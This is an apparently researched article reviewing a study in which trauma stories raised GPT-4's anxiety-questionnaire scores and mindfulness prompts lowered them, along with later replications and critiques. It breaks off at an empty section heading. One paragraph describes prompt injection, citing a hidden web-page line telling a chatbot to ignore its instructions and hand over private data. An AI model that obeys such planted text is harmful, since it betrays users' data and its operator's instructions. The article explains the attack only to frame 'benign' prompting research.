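# Ziv Ben-Zion's use of mindfulness texts to lower GPT-4's reported anxiety

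## Why researchers tried to calm a chatbot

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025) reports a short experiment on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI was using in ChatGPT at the time of the tests. The researchers gave the model first-person accounts of trauma, then a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety in people. Its score more than doubled. When they added a mindfulness exercise after the trauma story, the score fell most of the way back but stayed above its starting level.

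Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety", the psychologist's term for how anxious someone is at the moment rather than in general, as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers on a scale designed for humans. They do not think that the model feels anxious. Their term "reported anxiety" refers to the total score from those answers.

The researchers' worry was practical. People already talk to chatbots about their mental health, and products such as Woebot and Wysa deliver parts of cognitive behavioural therapy through chat. Someone who wants help with a trauma is likely to describe it. If the description changes how the model then treats that person, anyone running such a service would want to know and to have an inexpensive way to reverse the change.

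### The researchers

Ziv Ben-Zion is a clinical neuroscientist who usually studies trauma in people. He wrote his doctorate at Tel Aviv University on the brain and cognitive measures that predict how post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) develops. He then trained at Yale, partly in Ilan Harpaz-Rotem's PTSD laboratory, according to his University of Haifa staff page, *Ben-Zion Ziv, Dr*. He now teaches at Haifa and runs a laboratory there on resilience and recovery.

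Harpaz-Rotem is one of Ben-Zion's ten co-authors on the GPT-4 paper. Another is Tobias Spiller, a psychiatrist and group leader in Zurich who had also worked with the Yale laboratory, according to the University of Zurich's *Tobias Spiller, PD Dr. med*. Ben-Zion is the first and corresponding author, but the Zurich press release, UZH News' *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, names Spiller as the leader of the study. The two drafted the manuscript together.

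Most of the expertise in testing language models came from the group of Eric Schulz, who directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich. His field is "machine psychology", which Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Eric Schulz* describes as applying psychology's experimental designs to AI models. Schulz's group had already produced the finding that motivated the project.

### Prompts, system instructions and fine-tuning

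A language model such as GPT-4 writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text so far. Engineers call the text the model is given the prompt. In a chat, the software includes the earlier conversation in the prompt with each new message, because the model retains nothing from one reply to the next.

This makes a model's answers sensitive to material that is irrelevant to the question. A story about a car crash can shift the answer to an unrelated question three paragraphs later, because the story is still part of the text that the model continues.

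The prompt usually begins with a system instruction, a set of standing directions from the service's operator on the model's role, tone and limits. A mental-health app might use it to tell the model to listen supportively and refer anyone in danger to a crisis line. Users normally don't see this instruction.

Developers can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This alters the model's numerical weights, so the change carries over into every later conversation. Ben-Zion and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for mental-health care takes large amounts of training data, computing power and human oversight. Developers can instead leave the weights alone and add text to the prompt. This requires little more than processing the extra text, and the effect lasts only while that text stays in the conversation.

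In security research, prompt injection means slipping text into a model's input to change what the model does. It is usually an attack, such as a web page with a hidden line that might direct a chatbot to ignore its instructions and hand over private data. The relaxation exercises work the same way, because someone other than the user adds them to the conversation. UZH News calls this use "benign prompt injection".

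### The questionnaire

Ben-Zion and colleagues measured GPT-4's reported anxiety with the state half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI-s), which has twenty items on how a person feels right now. The inventory's other twenty items cover how the person generally feels. The inventory dates from 1970 and was revised in 1983. In *Measures of Anxiety*, Julian (2011) counts it among the most widely used measures of general anxiety.

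Each item is a short statement, such as "I am tense" or "I am worried". GPT-4 had to answer each one with "Not at all" (1 point), "A little" (2), "Somewhat" (3) or "Very much so" (4). The total for the 20 items can range from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more anxiety.

Some of the items describe calm, so scorers have to reverse the scores for those. According to *Anxiety and Depression Among College Students Before and After the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, the score on ten of the state scale's twenty items is 5 minus the raw answer. Someone who answers "not at all" to every item therefore scores 50 rather than the minimum, because denying that one is calm earns as many points as saying that one is very tense.

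Ben-Zion and colleagues classify the total scores using bands from research on humans. A score of 20 to 37 means no or low anxiety, 38 to 44 moderate anxiety, and 45 to 80 high anxiety. They took the bands from a 2017 paper on patients receiving eye injections, and other clinical work uses them too, such as *Therapeutic effects of clonazepam in patients with burning mouth syndrome*.

These bands are a convention, and other sources divide the scores differently. *Comparison of the effect of self-selected and prescribed moderate-intensity aerobic exercise*, a trial with young women, counts only scores up to 30 as low and only those from 50 upwards as high. Julian mentions a suggested cut-off of 39 to 40 for clinically significant symptoms, but 54 to 55 for older adults. Healthy adults and students typically score 36 to 38 on the state scale, right at the border between "no or low" and "moderate".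 *Cannabis containing equivalent concentrations of delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) and cannabidiol (CBD)* takes this 36-to-38 norm from the inventory's originator, Charles Spielberger.

The answer options also differ slightly from the standard form. Julian lists "somewhat" as the second option and "moderately so" as the third, but the GPT-4 version puts "somewhat" third, where it earns 3 points instead of 2. This probably doesn't affect comparisons between GPT-4 scores, but it is a reason to treat the human bands as a rough guide to size. Even in people, a high score is not a diagnosis, and Julian cites studies in which the inventory failed to distinguish anxious patients from depressed ones.

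### The earlier study of anxious prompts

The idea that a chatbot might need calming goes back to 2023, when Schulz's group was still in Tübingen. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) ran tests on GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. The tests came from computational psychiatry, which uses mathematical models of learning and decision-making to study disordered behaviour. Kristin Witte and Akshay Jagadish, who were joint first authors, and Schulz, who was senior author, also co-wrote the GPT-4 paper.

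They used a different questionnaire, the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA), and took from it the 21 items on trait anxiety, such as "I feel agonized over my problems". They first had to check whether the model answered consistently, since language models tend to change their choice when the options are reordered. They gave GPT-3.5 every item in all 24 possible orders of the four options, then did the same with reworded items. When they split the orderings randomly into halves, the mean answers per item correlated at 0.81. The correlation between original and reworded items was lower, at 0.52, though the overall averages were almost identical at 2.20 on the one-to-four scale. A sample of 300 people averaged 1.98.

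The team next had GPT-3.5 write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. They then placed the passage before each questionnaire item. The average answer was 2.53 after anxious text, 2.03 after neutral text and 1.77 after happy text. Trait items are meant to measure a lasting disposition in people, but about 100 words of anxious text raised GPT-3.5's average answer by half a point compared with neutral text.

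A questionnaire score alone would be of little interest, so Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for effects on other behaviour. In one task, GPT-3.5 chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After reading anxious text, it switched between machines more often, made less use of what it had learned, and won less than it did after happy text.

The result that mattered most for the later work came from a test of social bias that asks questions about short, ambiguous scenes. In one, the narrator saw a grandson and his grandfather outside a Walmart trying to book an Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and "the grandfather" counts as biased. Other scenes deal with gender, nationality, race and ethnicity, and socio-economic status.

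GPT-3.5 gave biased answers more often after anxious text than after neutral text. The regression coefficient was 0.35, or roughly 40% higher odds of a biased answer. Happy text also raised bias above the neutral level, with a coefficient of 0.12, or about 13% higher odds, so the model was least biased when the prompt had no emotional content.

To check whether emotional text just made the model worse at answering questions of any kind, the team wrote versions of the scenes that stated who had the trouble. They kept the ones GPT-3.5 got right, then removed that information and looked at whether the model relied on the stereotype. It did so more often after anxious text than after neutral or happy text. The team also produced thirty new passages graded from very happy to very anxious. The intended level of anxiety correlated strongly with the questionnaire score (0.78) and more weakly with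 bias (0.35). The correlation between the score and bias was 0.31, so the score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in bias between passages.

In 2024 the group revised the paper to cover twelve models, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, Google's text-bison and Meta's Llama 2. Six of the twelve, including GPT-4, answered the questionnaire consistently, and anxious text raised the score in all six. On the bias test, when anxious text changed an answer, it changed towards the stereotype at least 80% of the time in every consistent model except Claude-1, compared with 67% for random answering. But in this version neutral text raised bias about as much as anxious text did, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no link between the questionnaire score and bias in GPT-4 and Claude-1. They also changed the title's wording from "increases exploration and bias" to the more guarded "can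 induce bias".

This is a problem for the later study, which used GPT-4. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite the 2023 version, whose data come from GPT-3.5, for the claim that anxious prompts make bias worse, and they cite the revision mainly for the consistency of the questionnaire answers. UZH News did not distinguish between the models and told readers that negative content makes ChatGPT more racist or sexist. That may be true of some versions of ChatGPT, but the group's own evidence for it in GPT-4 was thin.

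In 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues advised describing a problem to a model as factually and neutrally as possible. That is sensible advice for a programmer, but a mental-health service can hardly ask its users to describe an assault neutrally. They also wrote that "psychotherapy is just a form of prompt-engineering for humans." If so, techniques that calm a distressed person might also work as prompts. The trauma researchers already had a candidate in mindfulness-based stress reduction, which clinicians had tested in a randomised trial with veterans with PTSD.

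Ben-Zion and colleagues hypothesized that if distressing text makes a model's biases worse, calming text placed after it might undo the harm without retraining the model. They expected relaxation prompts to reduce what they call "state-dependent biases", which come and go with the content of a conversation, unlike the lasting biases that come from training. They then measured the questionnaire score but did not repeat the bias test.

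## The experiment and its scores

Ben-Zion and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and March 2024. They tested a single version of GPT-4, gpt-4-1106-preview, through OpenAI's API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. The model answered the STAI-s questionnaire under three conditions. At baseline, it received only the questionnaire. In the condition the researchers call "anxiety-induction", it received a trauma text and then the questionnaire. In the last condition, it received a trauma text, then a relaxation text, then the questionnaire.

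### Twenty separate calls

The researchers gave GPT-4 the twenty STAI-s items in separate API calls, whereas a person fills in the whole questionnaire in one sitting. Each call contained a system instruction, the text or texts for that condition, and one item with its four answer options. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer for its "current state", as a person would report feelings in the moment.

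The researchers gave GPT-4 each questionnaire item in a separate conversation. To get a single score for the car accident story, they sent the whole story twenty times, each time followed by a different item. When GPT-4 rated "I am worried", it had no access to its rating of "I am tense". The "state" existed only in the text sent with each item, which was about 300 words with a trauma text alone and about 600 with an exercise added. So the model did not become anxious during the story, stay anxious through the questionnaire and calm down during the exercise.

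Spiller told UZH News that inserting the calming text was similar to a therapist leading a patient through an exercise. The comparison is a little generous, because in the published procedure GPT-4 never replies to the story or carries out the exercise. Each call already contains both texts, and the model only chooses an answer. Ben-Zion and colleagues leave conversations with several turns, which would be more like a real support chat, to future research.

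The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the likeliest next piece of text, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, or nearly the same. The repeated runs still gave different totals, mainly because the researchers shuffled the four answer options and their numbers between runs. Shuffling protects the result against a model that favours, say, whichever option comes first. It also means that the spread between runs shows how much GPT-4's answers depend on the layout of the question, so it is not comparable to the spread between people in a human study.

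Ben-Zion and colleagues ran the questionnaire five times at baseline and five times after each trauma text, but only once for each pairing of a trauma text with a relaxation text. That gives 1,100 scored answers, excluding the controls. They also describe testing every item, in its original and reworded forms, with the answer options in every possible order, but they give no scores from those checks.

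### The stories and the exercises

All five trauma texts are first-person accounts, each about 300 words long. The original, labelled "Military", describes a typical traumatic experience of the kind used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers had GPT-4 draft variations on it, and two senior authors edited the drafts by hand so that style and length matched. "Accident" is about a motor vehicle accident, "Ambush" about an ambush in an armed conflict, "Disaster" about a natural disaster, and "Interpersonal Violence" about an attack by a stranger.

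The team made the relaxation texts in the same way. The original, "Generic", draws on exercises from mindfulness-based stress reduction for veterans with PTSD. "Body" directs attention to bodily sensations, while "Sunset" and "Winter" describe nature scenes. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write the fifth, "Chat-GPT", to suit chatbots. HealthDay's *Chatbots Show Signs of Anxiety, Study Finds* (2025) quotes one of the exercises: "Picture yourself on a tropical beach, the soft, warm sand cushioning your feet."

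GPT-4 therefore helped write most of the stories that raised its score and most of the exercises that lowered it. This may not matter much, since the two original texts also worked, but using ten texts written by people would have removed the doubt about whether GPT-4's involvement affected the scores.

The clinical programme behind the 300-word exercises took eight weekly group sessions of two and a half hours and a day-long retreat in a trial with veterans. Participants learned to attend to the present moment without judging it. The 116 veterans received either this programme or group therapy focused on their current problems. Two months after treatment, the mindfulness group's average on a PTSD symptom checklist that runs from 17 to 85 had fallen from 63.6 to 54.4, compared with a fall from 58.8 to 56.0 in the other group. The trial's investigators called the effect modest, and the mindfulness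 group was no more likely to have lost the PTSD diagnosis. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the technique as clinically validated for reducing anxiety, but the trial's main measure was PTSD symptoms. A result in people who attended a two-month course is a reason to try the exercises on a chatbot, but it is very little evidence that they will work there.

### The scores

At baseline, GPT-4's reported anxiety averaged 30.8, which is in the "no or low anxiety" band for humans, with a standard deviation of 3.96 across the five runs. After the trauma texts, the average was 67.8, far into the "high" band. The Accident text had the smallest effect, at 61.6, and the Military text had the largest, at 77.2, less than three points below the top of the scale. When a relaxation text followed the trauma text, the average was 44.4, on the border between "moderate" and "high".

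The trauma texts had thus added 37.0 points, and the relaxation texts removed 23.4 of them, or about 63%. The other 13.6 points remained.

Ben-Zion and colleagues instead report that the total score rose by more than 100%, then fell by about 33%, and ended 50% above baseline (44% by their own averages). These percentages are hard to interpret because the lowest possible total on the STAI-s is 20. If the questionnaire gave 0 to 3 points per item instead of 1 to 4, the same answers would total 10.8, 47.8 and 24.4, and the trauma texts would have more than quadrupled the score instead of doubling it. The 63% would stay the same, so it is the better summary of how much of the rise the exercises reversed.

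The scores differ widely between texts, which the averages don't show. The table below gives GPT-4's score for each trauma text, first with no exercise (the average of five runs) and then with each exercise (one run each).

| Trauma text | No exercise | Chat-GPT | Body | Generic | Sunset | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 61.6 | 34 | 37 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 44 | 53 |
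| Disaster | 71.4 | 31 | 41 | 40 | 53 | 53 |
| Interpersonal Violence | 63.6 | 31 | 36 | 38 | 46 | 45 |
| Military | 77.2 | 45 | 56 | 67 | 70 | 70 |

The exercise that GPT-4 wrote for chatbots lowered the score for Disaster from 71.4 to 31, which is essentially the baseline, and also lowered Interpersonal Violence to 31. Military fell only from 77.2 to 70 when Sunset or Winter followed it, so each of those exercises removed less than a sixth of what the story had added. Ben-Zion and colleagues write that the exercises reduced anxiety "though not to baseline", which is true of the average but not of every pairing of story and exercise.

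Some averages printed in the typeset table don't match its cells. The 25 cells average 45.3, not 44.4, and the Sunset column averages 52.0, not 47.6. The mistake is probably in the first four Sunset cells, because all the printed row and column averages would be right if those cells were 31, 30, 54 and 53. The main result barely changes, since an average of 45.3 would mean that the exercises removed 61% of the added points instead of 63%.

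Military stands out on either reading. The exercises removed about a third of the points that this story had added, and at least two thirds of those added by each of the others. Ben-Zion told The Jewish Press (2025) that military trauma had produced the strongest response, and UZH News reported the same of "military experiences and combat situations". But Ambush, also a combat story, scored 65.0, below the natural disaster. Military was also the original from which GPT-4 made the variations. With one story per subject, there is no way to tell whether its high score comes from the subject or from how its author wrote it.

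The Chat-GPT exercise lowered reported anxiety most, to an average score of 35.6 across the five stories, and Winter lowered it least, to 54. HealthDay quotes Ben-Zion as calling the chatbot's own exercise "the most effective prompt to reduce its anxiety almost to base line". Each score comes from a single run, so exercises with similar scores are hard to rank. When the researchers repeated a trauma text with the answer options shuffled, the totals differed by 4 to 10 points, so the three-point difference between Body and Generic after the accident story could be chance. Chat-GPT scored at least 14 points lower than Winter after each of the five stories, which is more than that variation.

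### The neutral texts

Any 300 words placed before a question might change the answer, even if they are not upsetting, so the researchers used a neutral text as a control at each step. They replaced the trauma story with a passage on two-chamber legislatures that GPT-4 had written. For the relaxation step, they kept the trauma story and followed it with part of a vacuum-cleaner manual instead of a relaxation text.

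Ben-Zion and colleagues report that the neutral text produced a lower score than any trauma text and lowered the score less than any relaxation text did. They give no numbers for either comparison in the article and refer readers to the project's online repository. Spiller was more definite, telling UZH News that the neutral text had caused no increase.

Press reports confused the two controls. UZH News describes the vacuum-cleaner manual as the comparison for the trauma stories, but the researchers used it as the control for the relaxation step. HealthDay reports that ChatGPT scored 30.8 after being given the manual. That figure is the baseline score, measured when GPT-4 had been given only its instructions and the questionnaire.

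The missing score for the manual is the more serious gap. A relaxation text adds calming content, but it also puts 300 words between the trauma story and the question, which is all the manual does. If GPT-4 scored 67 after a trauma story and the manual, nearly all of the 23.4-point fall would be due to the calming content. If it scored 58, distance or dilution would account for almost half. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the manual's effect as "minimal", which suggests a score closer to 67, but readers can't calculate how much of the fall came from the calming content without the actual score.

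Ben-Zion's team also used only one neutral text at each step. The revised version of the earlier study of anxious prompts, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues' *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, used ten anxious and ten neutral texts and ran each with ten random orders of the answer options. Using ten neutral texts would largely average out an odd effect of any one of them, which is not possible with a single passage on legislatures.

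### Limits of the design

Ben-Zion and colleagues write that the scores "rose significantly" after the trauma texts, but when describing their statistics, they mention only totals, averages and standard deviations, not a significance test. Coda-Forno and colleagues did report significance tests for the difference between their anxious and neutral texts.

The directions of the two main effects are clear even without a statistical test. The five baseline totals averaged 30.8 with a standard deviation of 3.96, so none can have been above 37, while the lowest of the 25 totals after a trauma text was 58. The fall after an exercise is almost as clear. With each of the 25 pairs of story and exercise, GPT-4 scored lower than in any of the five runs with the same story and no exercise.

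The experiment gives limited evidence about how GPT-4 responds to other texts, because it used only five stories and five exercises, most of them variations on two originals. More runs with reshuffled options would make the results for these ten texts more precise but would not address this limitation. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that the length and wording of the texts might also affect the results. Some of the printed statistics are also hard to reproduce. The paper gives the standard deviation for the trauma condition as 8.94, but the 25 totals in the researchers' own table have a standard deviation of 6.4.

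The researchers report no condition in which GPT-4 got a relaxation text without a trauma text, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 13.6 points above baseline comes from each. The whole difference may be a lingering effect of the trauma story, or some of it may come from the exercise itself, if a passage about breathing and bodily sensations draws slightly more anxious answers than no passage at all. The trauma story clearly still has some effect, because the same five exercises left GPT-4 at an average of 61.6 after the Military story and around 40 after the others.

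The order of the texts never varied either. The exercise always came after the story and just before the question. A run with the exercise first and the story second would have shown whether calming text has to come last to lower the score. This would matter to anyone running a support service, because a user who has just described an assault may well keep describing it after the service inserts its exercise.

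The experiment used one model and measured only its questionnaire answers. Ben-Zion and colleagues chose a single model for consistency and because it was widely used, and they call for tests on others. A team in Dresden has since run a similar experiment on six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), the team used standard prompts to induce seven states, including anxiety, sadness and anger, and then reduced them with mindfulness-based strategies such as a breathing exercise. The pattern of a rise followed by a partial or complete fall is therefore probably not unique to gpt-4-1106-preview, though the Dresden team used its own prompts and rating scales, so the effects may differ in size.

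Researchers may no longer be able to repeat the 2025 study directly. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that the company had shut off gpt-4-1106-preview on 26 March 2026. Jakob Kather, one of the Dresden researchers, told TU Dresden that an advantage of experiments on language models is that "we can repeat identical conditions as often as needed". This is true of models such as Llama, whose weights researchers can download and keep, but a model that exists only on a company's servers can be tested only until the company switches it off.

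## What the lower score measures

The relaxation texts lowered GPT-4's reported anxiety by about 23 points on average. The drop has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

One possible explanation is mimicry. GPT-4's training data contain many accounts of frightened people who breathe slowly and feel better, so after a trauma story and a mindfulness exercise, a calmer answer to "I am tense" is a likely continuation. If this is right, GPT-4's scores should roughly match a well-read person's guess at how a human would score after reading the same texts.

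Alternatively, the exercise may change an internal representation, such as one of fear or calm, that also affects the model's behaviour elsewhere. If so, the model should also behave differently on tasks unrelated to anxiety questionnaires, and altering the representation directly should change the score even if the prompt stays the same.

The third explanation is that the extra text dilutes the trauma story's influence. If so, any other passage should also lower the score, and passages of equal length should lower it by similar amounts.

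The study's controls mainly test dilution. The vacuum-cleaner manual does so directly, and Ben-Zion and colleagues call its effect minimal. Comparing the exercises also tests it. After the disaster story, GPT-4 scored 31 with the exercise written for chatbots and 53 with the winter scene. All five exercises are equally long, so length alone can't explain the 22-point gap.

The controls can't distinguish mimicry from an internal change, because calming words would lower the score and a manual wouldn't under either explanation. Both explanations can also be true. A model must represent calm somehow to continue a story as a calm person would, but it is not known how much else that representation affects.

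### Ben-Zion's explanation

Ben-Zion himself favours mimicry as the explanation for the lower score. In a radio interview, Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025), he guessed that the model recognises the exercises as "more positive techniques" and so gives less anxious answers. He said it may even identify them as mindfulness, because so much text on the internet describes mindfulness as effective against anxiety. In his view, anxiety did not really fall, because the models "didn't really have anxiety".

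This is more cautious than parts of the paper, which describe GPT-4 as "negatively affected by emotional text" and refer to "fluctuations in its anxiety state". But mimicry may still be harmful. Ben-Zion also told Marketplace that models give more prejudiced answers after anxious prompts. He described this too as mimicking humans, who he said stereotype more when they are anxious. If so, even a change in bias would not show that the model has an anxiety-like state, because it might be imitating an anxious person's prejudices along with their questionnaire answers.

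### The instruction to imagine being human

The full system instruction is in the project's online repository rather than the paper. A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *Digital therapists get stressed too, study finds*, quotes one line that Ben-Zion gave the model: "Imagine yourself being a human being with emotions." He presumably put this in the prompt. The article describes him as inserting it into the chatbot's "source code", which outside researchers can't edit.

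Jesse Anderson, whom the article calls an AI expert, thought the line could be "leading to more emotion than normal". Ben-Zion replied that a digital therapist, like a human therapist, needs access to the full range of emotional experience: "For mental health support, you need some degree of sensitivity, right?"

That is a reason to want a sensitive chatbot, but it doesn't answer Anderson's objection to the measurement. The paper's description of the procedure suggests that the instruction to imagine having emotions was in every prompt. If so, it can't explain the rise and fall by itself, because GPT-4 scored only 30.8 at baseline. It could still have made both changes larger, since combining it with a first-person trauma story and a question about feelings is close to asking GPT-4 to play a part. Running the test without the instruction would show how much it matters, but the paper reports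 no such run.

### Repeats on other models

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), psychiatry researchers Marc-André Schulz (not Eric Schulz, who co-wrote the original study) and Scheuber repeated the trauma-then-relaxation test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The score rose after the trauma stories and fell after the relaxation texts in all four models, so the basic result holds for models from four developers. All four are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the pair used to classify published studies.

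In the original data, the score fell somewhat after the vacuum-cleaner manual, but Schulz and Scheuber found no such fall in their new runs. Dilution may have contributed a little in the original GPT-4, but it doesn't seem to be a general explanation.

Schulz and Scheuber also tested whether the scores were mimicry. If the scores only reflect what people have written about trauma and relaxation, someone who knows that literature should be able to predict them without running the experiment. Schulz and Scheuber gave language models this task, showing them the texts, telling them what the experiment would measure, and asking what a person would score. They set aside GPT-4o's forecasts because it comes from the same developer as the original model. The other three models predicted the direction and approximate size of the rise and the fall, though not the score for each condition. None of the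 models reported any knowledge of the study, but a paper in the training data may influence a model's forecasts even if the model can't describe that paper when asked.

The successful forecasts show that this experiment can't distinguish mimicry from something like human anxiety, since either would produce the same answers. The problem is widespread. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that gave machines psychiatric labels or induced comparable states in them, and none of the studies of text-trained models included a test to exclude this kind of extrapolation.

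One exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score in repeated runs fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the forecasting models had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to study Sonnet 4.5's internals, not as evidence of an emotional state.

Schulz and Scheuber point out that in the Dresden experiment, the mindfulness text also lowered the anxiety ratings of models that had received no upsetting text, by more than half. This suggests that a relaxation text lowers ratings whether or not there is any distress to relieve, which is easy to explain if the models are just continuing a calm passage.

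Outside experts had similar doubts about the Dresden work. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea credited the team with checking that a neutral condition lowered the ratings far less than mindfulness did. He noted that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above baseline after the exercise, and wrote that it was unclear whether a model reproduces a state or "merely plays a role well". Alba María Mármol Romero, who researches AI and mental health at the University of Jaén, said that language models tend to infer the answer an evaluator wants.

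### A reset tool that did nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) shows how far wording alone can change a model's ratings of itself. Szeider had four models submit data to a validation system that rejected every submission with a new demand, and he didn't tell them that the task was impossible. With each action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its aversiveness (how unpleasant it was) from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

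In some runs the models could also call a tool that Szeider summarises as "restoring equilibrium". Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain" and said it would restore a neutral baseline. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, the next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. None of the 200 runs in the whole experiment succeeded.

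In the control runs, the models had a neutral tool, which reported that all systems were working normally. Szeider also tried the soothing description with a plainer reply from the tool, and the full version with an instruction to ignore the framing. The table gives the average change in rating after each use.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Soothing description only | Relief tool, told to ignore framing |
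|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −1.12 |

The models decided when to call the tools, which complicates the comparison. A model that calls the relief tool when its rating is unusually high would probably give a lower rating next time anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool. This only partly answers the objection, because a high rating is a better reason to call the relief tool than to check the system's status. His comparison of whole sessions is more convincing. Ratings rose in every model, but less when the relief tool was available. In Grok 4, they rose 1.26 points with the relief tool and 2.78 with the neutral one.

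The soothing description alone had an effect of −1.29 points across the four models, about the same as the full version. Szeider concludes that the description mattered more than the reply, though in Gemini a soothing reply with a plainer description worked just as well. The plainer description also mentioned a reset, so both descriptions were suggestive to some degree.

When instructed to ignore the framing, the models were supposed to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool. Gemini's −2.41 probably overstates the effect, since the plain average over its uses was −1.71. Opus never used the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable estimate.

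Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were false, and his data can't settle it. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, which the ratings accurately reflected, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

Unlike GPT-4 in Ben-Zion's study, Szeider's models took many actions in a row, chose the tool themselves and rated their own processing, with no trauma story or mindfulness exercise. Szeider could also compare the ratings with an outside fact, that the task was impossible, but nothing comparable exists for GPT-4's answer to "I am tense". His result shows that a drop in a model's self-ratings is weak evidence of relief, but given these differences, it doesn't show that the relaxation texts worked by suggestion. Someone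 could run a similar check on GPT-4's successors by replacing the exercise with one sentence stating that the narrator has just finished a relaxation exercise. If the score fell as far, the breathing instructions and beach imagery would be contributing very little to the drop.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

The best evidence that emotional text can change something inside a model comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a character who feels one of 171 emotions. They recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. This gave each emotion a "vector", a pattern of activity that goes with it.

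These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it.

The patterns also affect what the model does. The team asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's processing of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The text of the prompts stayed the same, so the difference can't come only from the model continuing their wording.

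A relaxation text may therefore change more than questionnaire answers. But the evidence comes from a different model than GPT-4, and the researchers altered that model's internal activity directly. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and don't by themselves track any one character's feelings, including those of the assistant that Claude plays. So a "fear" pattern during a trauma story may represent the narrator's fear. The model can still use patterns from earlier in the text when it answers, so a story could affect later answers without causing a lasting mood.

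In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. They see no such changes in Claude, only learned concepts of emotion that influence its output as any other context does. Sustained changes in attention, processing speed and responses would persuade them otherwise. Their argument is a good reason not to call GPT-4 anxious, but a learned concept that influences output can still make a chatbot's replies worse.

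Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the model whose score fell further than Schulz and Scheuber forecast. Anthropic's researchers could check whether the "calm" and "afraid" vectors change when the model reads a relaxation text, and whether blocking that change stops the score from falling. That would be a much better test than more questionnaires.

### Consistency and validity

Ben-Zion and colleagues concede that a questionnaire designed for humans may not suit a language model. But they argue that GPT models answer such questionnaires robustly, and they cite checks by Coda-Forno and colleagues.

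Consistency matters because a score that changed whenever someone reordered the options would measure nothing. But a consistent score doesn't show that the questionnaire is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, GPT-4 could probably answer the same questionnaire quite consistently as Hamlet, and the total would reflect what people have written about Hamlet.

Schulz and Scheuber set three conditions for using a human test on a machine. The score must have room to move in the direction of interest, the items must correlate with each other as they do in people, and the score must agree with behaviour that reflects the same trait or state. GPT-4's score had room to fall after the trauma stories. Ben-Zion's paper reports only total scores, so readers can't check the second condition. It doesn't measure behaviour, and the group's earlier work found no link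 between GPT-4's questionnaire score and its bias.

A mental-health service doesn't need to know whether the score measures anxiety, as long as a lower score reliably goes with better replies to users. Ben-Zion and colleagues didn't have GPT-4 reply to anyone, so they didn't test whether it does.

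## Calming text as a substitute for retraining

Ben-Zion and colleagues call inserting relaxation texts into a conversation a "less resource-intensive solution" than fine-tuning, though they don't give the cost of either. Spiller told UZH News that this "cost-effective approach" could make AI more stable and reliable in sensitive contexts, such as supporting people with mental illness, without extensive retraining.

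Ben-Zion suggested to Fortune that a future ChatGPT could automatically receive calming text before it responds to a user in distress (Rogelberg, 2025, *ChatGPT gets ‘anxiety’ from violent user inputs*). The reporter adds that "the science is not there yet". Ben-Zion's own comment that "we're not there yet" was about relying totally on AI instead of psychology and psychiatry.

### What the extra text costs

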